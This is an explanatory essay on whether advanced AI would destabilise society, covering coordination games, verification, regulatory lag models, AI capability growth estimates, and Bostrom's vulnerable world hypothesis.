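# Whether advanced AI would make society unstable, and how coordination and better information could help

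## What makes a society stable or unstable

A society, or a group of states at peace, is stable if it can take a shock without breaking down. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how the technology will affect stability. Some expect AI to improve faster than courts, regulators and treaties can adapt. Others expect it to steady those institutions, because it could give people better information and make agreements easier to reach. A third group fears whoever ends up controlling the information. These writers disagree partly about facts and partly because "unstable", "intelligence" and "coordination" each have more than one meaning, and an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

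### Change, instability and collapse

An institution is a lasting set of rules and offices, such as a court, a central bank or a treaty, that makes people's behaviour predictable. Slantchev (2005), in *Public Goods and Institutions*, a lecture for students of international relations, adds that institutions are self-enforcing. Each person has a reason to follow the rule as long as others do, just as drivers keep to one side of the road mostly because other drivers do. An institution can therefore fail without anyone repealing it, when enough people come to expect that others will stop following the rule.

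A society is unstable when it amplifies a shock instead of absorbing it, so that an institution or a peace breaks down. In a bank run, for example, suppose a rumour leads 100 depositors to withdraw their money, and each withdrawal frightens another *r* depositors, on average, into doing the same. If *r* is below 1, a total of 100 / (1 − *r*) depositors withdraw. That is 200 people when *r* is 0.5, which most banks would survive, and 1,000 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the run continues until the bank runs out of depositors or cash. The initial shock is the same in each case, so its size is a poor guide to the damage that follows.

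Rapid change is different from instability. Between 1871 and 1914, railways, electricity and mass political parties remade Europe, but its great powers fought no general war with one another. Then, in the summer of 1914, an assassination escalated into such a war in about five weeks. Collapse, where an institution stops working and does not recover, came later and only to some states. The Habsburg empire disappeared in 1918, while the British and French states survived the war. However, the political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that an important school of historians thinks leaders wanted the First World War. If they are right, the assassination was closer to a pretext than to a shock that escalated out of control.

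A stable society can also be a bad one. Melting Asphalt's *Common Knowledge*, a collection of blog posts, describes an oppressive regime whose citizens all know from experience that it is terrible, but can't count on the others knowing it too. Anyone who thinks of protesting expects to be alone, so protests stay small and the regime withstands them. By the definition above, that regime is stable. In the worst case, such an order becomes so durable that later generations cannot change it. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in.

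Some critics distrust stability as a goal for a broader reason. AI Frontiers' *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* traces much of the hostility toward AI safety proposals to Virginia Postrel's 1990s distinction between "dynamism", a world of constant creation and competition, and "stasis", a regulated world that prizes control. The critics' objection is fair against anyone who treats all fast change as a danger, but weaker against someone who worries about amplified shocks, because creation and competition also depend on reliable contracts and a stable currency.

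### Where order can fail

Order can fail between states, within a state, or through the acts of small groups and individuals, and each level has its own means of keeping order. According to Fearon, the threat of reprisal by a central government rules out organised violence within a well-ordered state, or at least makes it very dangerous. No agency can credibly make that threat to states. States also struggle to make lasting promises because, as Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, leaders who sincerely accept the present order cannot bind their successors to it.

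Within a state, failure means that the government can no longer enforce the law, settle disputes or get losers to accept the result of an election. At the level of small groups, it means that a few people can do more damage than the institutions around them can prevent or repair. Jervis gives a reason why the danger from small groups used to look minor. States are much harder to destroy than people are to kill, so they can take a fairly relaxed view of many threats. A technology that let a small group do as much harm as an army would make states less secure, and a treaty between governments would be a weak defence unless each government could also police its own territory.

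Instability can spread from one level to another, and how far it spreads depends on how vulnerable the people or states it reaches are. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could let revolutions on the Continent run their course. Austria had strong neighbours and discontented groups at home whom a foreign revolution might encourage, so an uprising in Italy that seemed distant to Britain was an emergency for Austria. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states.

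### Information and reasoning ability

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do most of the reasoning work of skilled professionals, cheaply enough for many people to use. The term covers such systems whether they arrive suddenly or gradually. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which capabilities leap ahead abruptly, but still describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for instance by running programs, sending messages or spending money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text and a person decides what to do with it.

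"Intelligence" has two meanings in this subject. Spy services use it for what they find out, and AI researchers use it for the ability to work things out. It is clearer to speak of information and reasoning ability. Information is knowledge of what others can do, intend or are doing, and of what is likely to happen. Reasoning ability is the capacity of a person or an AI system to work out what follows from information. For example, a government gets information from a satellite photograph of a half-built data centre, and needs reasoning ability to estimate from it when a rival could train a new model. A company that sells a more capable model adds to its customers' reasoning ability, but they may still know no more about what a foreign ministry has decided in private. The claim that more intelligence would make the world safer therefore combines a claim about information with a claim about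 reasoning ability, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### One payoff table, two remedies

Coordination means choosing actions jointly so that all do better than if each chose alone. More information does not necessarily bring more coordination, or the reverse, though people often mention the two together. A small table shows why. Two rivals, such as states or companies, each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or show restraint. The numbers are one rival's payoffs, and the same table applies to the other.

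| Own choice | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing, version one | 3 | 2 |
| Racing, version two | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will show restraint. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, while racing in version one yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, which happens when *p* is above 2/3. Each side wants to hold back if the other probably will, so reassurance is enough and neither side needs to punish the other.

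In version two, a lead over a restrained rival is worth 5, perhaps because it brings a lasting military advantage. Racing now has an expected value of 2 + 3*p*, compared with 4*p* for restraint. The difference is 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 because *p* cannot exceed 1. Better information would not help the rivals, because even a side that was certain of its rival's restraint would race and get 5. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 4 each. They need an agreement that penalizes racing. If the penalty is sure to be applied, more than 1 point makes restraint the best reply to restraint, and more than 2 makes it the best choice whatever the rival does.

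Game theorists call version one a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. They call version two a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis compared the two and asked what makes cooperation more likely in either. One of his answers is to reduce the harm to a state that cooperates when its rival doesn't. If the 0 in the table rises to 1, the threshold in version one falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis gave the example of a proposal from his own time to guarantee whites who left Rhodesia fair payment for their property. The guarantee would have made them more likely to stay, because nobody would have had to rush to leave first. Deposit insurance calms bank runs in the same way. In version two, however, a state still does better by racing even if the 0 rises to 1.

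In version two, only enforcement helps if the rivals meet just once. If they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, Jervis notes, racing is no longer the only rational choice. Suppose each side shows restraint until the other races, then races in every later round. Cheating gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round, so restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above 1/3. The threat of retaliation then enforces restraint without a court. It fails to do so if cheating stays secret or if a single race settles the matter for good, as some people expect with advanced AI.

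Verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word, is therefore important. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection as one of the things cooperation depends on. The table gives a rough idea of how much checking is enough. A party that cheats against a restrained rival gains 1 point, so if the penalty for racing is 4 points, the chance of detection has to be above one in four for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Inspectors don't need to catch every cheat, but the weaker the penalty, the higher the chance of detection has to be.

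There is some laboratory evidence that penalties help, though on a far smaller scale. *Learning from regulatory failure* reports an experiment in which groups managed a shared pool of resources. Nearly all the groups (96%) made a conservation agreement, but only about a third backed it with penalties. Groups with penalties reached a median of 397.5 tokens, against 357.7 for groups without. The groups chose whether to use penalties, so some of that gap may come from other differences between them. The result also may not apply to states, which can hide armies from each other.

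### Why honest talk is sometimes not enough

In version one, reassurance is enough, but private information can make it hard to give. Private information is something that one party knows about its strength or intentions and has reason to hide or misstate. Fearon stresses this incentive because the parties could fix simple ignorance by talking. In both versions of the table, a side that plans to race does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint. A side that sincerely planned to hold back would make the same promise, so the listener learns little from the promise alone.

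A government can learn a good deal more from an imperfect check. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 chance that its rival will hold back, just under the threshold, and so it plans to race. It then gets the results of an inspection that never wrongly flags a restrained rival and catches a racing one half the time. After a clean report, the chance of restraint rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.75, and holding back becomes the better choice. In version two, the same report would not change the government's decision.

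A commitment problem arises when an agreement would benefit everyone but at least one party will later gain by breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in a full harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later sees that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have nothing more to gain and won't help her. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and part of both crops rots. Neither farmer has a secret, and more reasoning ability would not save the corn, since she refuses because she reasons correctly. Private information and commitment problems both matter for war, where Fearon argues that there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting.

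Finally, a fact is "common knowledge" when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The encyclopedia gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the teacher will be late but may think that nobody else does. Once one student says it aloud, they can all act on it together.

Saying aloud what everyone already knows can change what people do, as another of the encyclopedia's examples shows. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until everyone messy has wiped her face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then realizes that if her face had been clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce and wiped her own face at the first ring. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. To do so, they needed both the cook's announcement,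 which gave them information about what the other knew, and the ability to reason from it.

The rivals in version one can be stuck in the same way. Both may prefer joint restraint, and each may know that the other does too. But if one government suspects that the other doubts its preference for restraint, it has reason to expect a race. A public declaration can settle this even if private assurances would not. Citizens under the oppressive regime have the same problem, and a crowd in the main square serves as their public declaration.

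### Which version is the real one

People who agree on the logic can still disagree about the numbers. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, compared three possibilities for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It favoured building, but it left out the best joint outcome, in which neither builds. In the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about how bad the outcome scored 0 in the table would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

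Scholars also disagree about how often each game fits. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) objects to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of collective action. *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* finds that states struggle to enforce agreements but coordinate fairly easily, and that a treaty can sometimes change their incentives. If that holds beyond environmental treaties, negotiators facing a prisoner's dilemma should look for terms that turn it into a coordination game, such as a modest penalty. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* is more sceptical and argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. That is a good reason not to predict a war or a treaty from a simple payoff table. The table is still useful for spotting proposals that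 offer information to parties who have an incentive to defect.

Anyone judging a claim about AI and stability can ask six questions, in this order. At which level would order fail? What is the shock, and what would amplify it? Is that order worth keeping? Do the parties lack information, the reasoning ability to use it, or a way to commit to an agreement? If they agreed, could anyone verify that they were keeping the agreement? Who would control the remedy?

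## Whether capabilities change faster than institutions can respond

Institutions usually take time to respond effectively when a technology they govern creates a new danger. A long response lag does little harm if the danger grows slowly. The worry about AI is that dangers could multiply many times over within a lag that used to be tolerable. How realistic this is depends on how quickly AI improves, how quickly people put it to use, and whether institutions can respond faster.

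### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their argument starts from the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the amount of mental work AI systems can do grows far faster. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after training add another threefold gain a year.

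Rapid growth in AI's research effort is hard to notice while AI does little of the research. As an invented example, suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort, growing 5% a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. The total is 115 after one year, 210 after two and about 1,100 after three. A forecast based on the first year's growth would be far too low.

The weakest step in the argument is from research effort to progress. More thinking produces results quickly in mathematics and computer science, but much less quickly where researchers have to wait for a particle accelerator or a clinical trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and they also treat the whole scenario as uncertain. They think such an acceleration is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade.

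One thought experiment shows what this pace would mean for governments by replaying the years 1925 to 2025 ten times faster. In this version, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

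If research became ten times faster, people would not think, negotiate or learn ten times faster too. This difference matters because if everything sped up equally, history would end in the same place, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some official timetables are also hard to shorten. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

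### Agreements need payoffs that stay put

Rapid change can also undermine cooperation, which depends on payoffs staying the same long enough for people to learn them. In the stag hunt described earlier, each rival holds back if it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. It bases that estimate largely on the other's record. If a technical advance turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, ten years of restraint under the old payoffs are poor evidence of what the rival will do under the new ones.

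Repeated dealings also give less protection when an advance raises the reward for racing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint was the better choice as long as the chance of another round was above 1/3. Suppose an advance raises the reward for racing against a restrained rival from 5 points to 9. Cheating then gains 5 points immediately instead of 1, so restraint is the better choice only if the chance of another round is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If both sides put that chance at one half, an agreement that was stable before the advance would now break down, even though neither side had become more hostile.

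New technology can also shift the payoffs against racing, for instance by making a race more expensive. And people can still plan for fast change when they know its direction, as with steadily cheaper shipping. Problems arise when the parties can't tell which payoffs they face, or disagree about them.

### A late answer can be worse than a weak one

A simple model shows what delay does to an institution that is trying to correct a mistake. Let *x* be the error in a safety rule, positive if the rule is too lax and negative if it is too strict. In each period the institution corrects a fraction *k* of the error it saw *d* periods ago:

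x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

The table starts with an error of 100 that appears out of nowhere, and follows it for ten periods.

| Correction and delay | Start | Period 2 | Period 4 | Period 6 | Period 8 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.8, no delay | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* = 0.8, delay of one | 100 | 20 | −76 | 33 | 29 | −38 |
| *k* = 0.8, delay of two | 100 | 100 | −60 | −156 | 4 | 215 |
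| *k* = 0.3, delay of two | 100 | 100 | 40 | −11 | −26 | −16 |

With no delay, the error disappears. With a delay of one period, the rule swings between too lax and too strict, but the swings slowly die out. With a delay of two periods, the swings grow. Because its reports are out of date, the institution keeps tightening the rule after it is strict enough, then loosens it too far. By period 10, the error is more than twice what it would have been if the institution had done nothing. In the last row, the delay is still two periods, but the institution makes weaker corrections and the swings die out.

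Levin and May (1976) studied equations of this kind for population biology in *A note on difference-delay equations*. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits them and the mathematician Kuruklis with the exact condition for stability. In the notation used here, the error dies out if and only if *k* is above 0 and below 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period and about 0.62 with a delay of two. With a delay of nine periods it is about 0.17, so the institution can safely correct less than about a sixth of the error it sees each time.

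When events speed up, the same delay spans more periods of change. If the situation used to change once a year and now changes every six months, a one-year lag grows from one period to two, and an institution that still makes corrections of 0.8 in each period moves from the second row of the table to the third. The risk is limited to institutions that keep responding to each new alarm at full strength, using old information. An institution that spread the same yearly correction over more periods would be about as stable as before.

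The model assumes that the error does not grow by itself, so it does not show that institutions should always respond gently. Suppose the danger multiplies by *g* each period if left alone, and the delay is one period. The correction *k* then has to be larger than *g* − 1 to outweigh the growth and smaller than 1 to avoid growing swings. If the danger doubles every period, *g* is 2 and no value of *k* meets both conditions. The institution then has to shorten its delay, slow the danger's growth or act before it sees the error.

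Real institutions can forecast, account for corrections they have ordered that have not yet taken effect, and agree on a response in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest naming a trigger that would mark the start of an acceleration, such as AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that officials don't spend the critical months arguing about whether anything unusual is happening.

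Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, blame the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, on trading programs that reacted to one another within milliseconds. They argue more generally that societies have survived with conflicting goals because the consequences arrived slowly and often stayed local, and that AI removes those buffers. But regulators responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Circuit breakers take people weeks or months to design, but they act almost instantly once they are in place.

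Sornette and colleagues recommend deliberately keeping some friction, such as compulsory waiting periods before AI systems carry out irreversible decisions. This fits the model as long as the friction slows the event, since slowing the regulator makes things worse. Their historical evidence supports their conclusion only weakly, because they list crises in which speed did harm, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, without counting the many times when systems sped up without harm. They also accept that wide access to powerful tools can distribute power more evenly in simple settings, though they doubt that it does in real economies.

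### Measuring the lag

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in August 2026, about 63 months after the proposal.

The usual measure of how fast AI capabilities grow comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's long-run estimate is that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it doubled nine times in the 63 months the EU spent writing its law and phasing it in, so the tasks within reach became about 500 times longer.

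More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, but they differ. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) put it at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks, using the stricter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Because growth compounds, these differences matter a great deal for a law that takes two years.

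| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 11-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity tasks, 80% horizon | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |

The highest figure is based on the shortest run of data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) also reported a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The test is also running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A doubling time of around four months is a reasonable estimate for the recent past, but these tasks can't show whether the pace has since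 risen or fallen.

The 63-month figure is also open to question. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. If we count from November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT introduced the public to such models, the lag is about 44 months, or roughly six doublings at the slower rate. The addition also shows that legislators revised the law while writing it, unlike the institution in the delay model, which responds to an old reading of the problem.

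The lag is longer than 63 months for the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is 79 months after the proposal. The delay is meant to give companies more time to prepare, but anyone relying on the rules for protection has to wait longer.

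### The case for slow effects

A time horizon measures performance on test tasks, which can be a poor guide to usefulness at work, so a doubling every four or seven months doesn't show that AI's effects on society double at that rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument from this gap between test performance and usefulness in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will be able to steer it along the way. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

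"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new methods from the building of products, and both from adoption, the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. It argues that different factors limit the speed of each stage. Its main historical example is electric power. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification had still done little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

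Safety concerns further slow the development and adoption of AI where errors can cause serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Learning by trial and error is also slow outside a simulation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for public roads.

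Counting users can exaggerate how far adoption has gone. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites a survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

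Later figures for American firms are consistent with this. On the same Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). If growth continued at that rate, the share would double in about 28 months, or between 22 and 37 months allowing for rounding. By that measure, the AI Act's 63 months contain about two doublings instead of nine. However, the question does not measure how heavily each firm uses AI, so a firm that moves from drafting emails with AI to running much of its business with AI agents is counted the same way before and after.

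### Replies to that case

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, thinks these limits are temporary. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with systems capable enough to overcome the obstacles on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. A system that designs its own successor can improve without waiting for factories to be rebuilt.

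Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of the obstacles lie outside the technology. A better model still needs customers who trust it, data that companies are reluctant to share and, in many fields, a licence. However, they concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Their answer is persuasive for hospitals and courts but less so for AI research, where the developer is also the customer and needs few outside permissions.

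*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, argues that slow effects would not make AI an ordinary technology, because a transformation can take decades and still be unlike anything before it. That seems right, but it does not settle how quickly AI will change society, and a slow transformation at least gives institutions time to learn.

Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Narayanan and Kapoor think that the social effects of AI are hard to predict, and they want institutions that can recover from surprises and adapt to them. They also accept that gradual rollout no longer gives people time to adjust. Dial-up internet reached households over years, as prices fell, whereas a new chatbot feature reaches everyone on the day of its release, and each person has to decide at once whether to use it. Both sides think that courts, regulators and large organisations change slowly. MacAskill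 and Moorhouse think that fast technology will therefore outpace these institutions, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that the institutions will slow the technology down.

The harm from a slow institutional response depends on whether the use of AI needs the institution's permission. If a hospital takes five years to approve a diagnostic system, the delay does little damage because the system isn't used there in the meantime. A fraudster needs no approval to use a chatbot, so he can go ahead however slowly the police respond.

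### Speeding up the institutions

AI can also shorten the lag, for instance by helping officials draft rules, sift evidence and test the likely effects of a policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare for this now. They noted that in 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Changing procurement rules and training staff takes time, so a government that waits for an emergency before doing so will not have the tools when the emergency begins.

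The EU's AI Act suggests how much AI could speed up lawmaking. The Act took about 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and it set a further 24 months before enforcement over general-purpose models began. If AI had halved the first period, the total would still have been about 44 months. Much of that first period was spent on bargaining between governments and the European Parliament, which better drafting tools would not necessarily have shortened. Legislators chose the length of the second. They could choose shorter transition periods, or give regulators standing powers to use when a defined danger appears, but companies would then have less time to prepare and courts less chance to object.

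For dangers that build up through widespread use, such as lost jobs or dependence on a few suppliers, adoption figures are the better measure of how long institutions have to respond, and by that measure they have several years. Average adoption is a poor guide to dangers that need only one capable user. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, the hospital is at risk even though 78% of firms have yet to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, since much of it is secret and has its own dynamics, so their reassuring conclusions don't apply to it.

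## Whether destructive abilities spread to too many people

When one person is enough to cause great harm, the danger grows with the number of people capable of it. For most of history, large-scale destruction took an army or heavy industry, so few people could attempt it. Some writers fear that technology is removing this barrier, and AI could speed this up by supplying expertise that used to take years to learn.

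### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

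His main example is a world with "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the imagined world, physicists in the 1930s discover that they can make a bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long, because he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments could not have collected all the glass and metal either. A few hundred people, each destroying one city for reasons of their own, could then have ruined civilisation.

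Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom set the threshold high enough that even people who distrust surveillance might accept a lot of it to prevent such an event.

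The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People and states have widely differing motives, and some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly themselves.

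Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few ill-meaning people are enough | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it | "Safe first strike": whichever side launches its nuclear weapons first survives |
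| 2b | A great many people have an incentive to do slight damage, and it adds up | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology that has a hidden danger | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into an exotic form of matter |

Technologies can have hidden dangers. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute to the reaction.

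Only type 1 depends on destructive ability spreading widely, and the more harm each attack does, the less widely the ability has to spread. Bostrom imagines a technology that takes five semi-skilled people a year to use. Most cities would probably survive if it produced one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably end within a few years if it produced a disease that killed billions after a single release.

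### How access multiplies risk

Suppose *N* people have access to a destructive technology, and each independently has a chance *p*, say one in a million, of using it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| People with access | Chance of an attack in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
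| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody in the bottom row is more dangerous than anybody in the top row. There are just more of them.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. If *E* people can each end civilisation and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, the median survival time is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. To estimate *E*, Sotos counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques published over eight years. He found about 1.56 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If *E* is 180,000, the median survival time is about 39 years when *P* is one in ten million and about 3,900 years when *P* is one in a billion.

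Sotos has no data to choose between those two figures. He also assumes that someone will discover a technique that gives these authors the power to end civilisation, and that the first attempt always succeeds, so his forecasts are little more than illustrations. But the formula shows that if ten times as many people gain access, each must be a tenth as likely to attack for the risk to stay the same.

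Sotos calls his survival times a best case for any given average *P*, because variation around the average makes matters worse. That is true of differences between people, but uncertainty about the average itself lowers the risk. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking this year, the chance of at least one attack is 63%. If one of them is certain to attack and the rest never would, the average is the same but the chance of an attack is 100%. If they all have the same chance, but it is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the chance of an attack is only 43%.

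### Whether invention has to go this way

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that the premise "if technological development continues" begs the question. Bostrom treats invention as close to random, which means governments can only react once a dangerous technology appears. Ćirković replies that uncontrolled invention is part of the disorder, and that it makes more sense to tackle the problem there. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show where the dangerous ones are so that people could avoid developing them. He points out that a car bewilders most drivers, but a mechanic with a good mental map of it can find the fault.

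Bostrom partly does this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and he supports "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A full map would be much harder to make than a mechanic's map, which covers cars that already exist. Ćirković answers such doubts by listing experts' mistaken claims that something was impossible, such as Orville Wright's claim that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these examples also show how badly experts foresee technology, and the map depends on their foresight.

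A good map of dangerous technologies would also help attackers. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) suggests that for some of these technologies, knowing what to look for is almost enough to create them. He thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several founders of today's leading AI companies.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He believed this for most of his life and now doubts it. Neither hypothesis is testable in the usual sense, because both are about all possible technologies. To illustrate hidden vulnerability, Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants never see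 a fire until they learn enough chemistry to start one that burns everything. He has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows why a safe past is weak evidence about the safety of things nobody yet knows how to do.

Defences also improve. Nielsen notes that fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-resistant materials, fire services and building laws. Some advocates of fast, open research conclude that acceleration is safer because, if every dangerous technology has an antidote, faster progress shortens the time between the danger and its antidote. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, cutting that time from ten years to five reduces the total risk from about 10% to about 5%.

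However, an antidote protects people only once they have it. Sotos points out that to stop an engineered disease, health services would have to detect it, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease took hold. If research takes six of the ten years and distribution takes four, doubling the speed of research only cuts the wait to seven years. Attackers may also switch to a new method that needs a new defence. Faster research therefore helps more with software, where a fix can spread quickly, than with disease.

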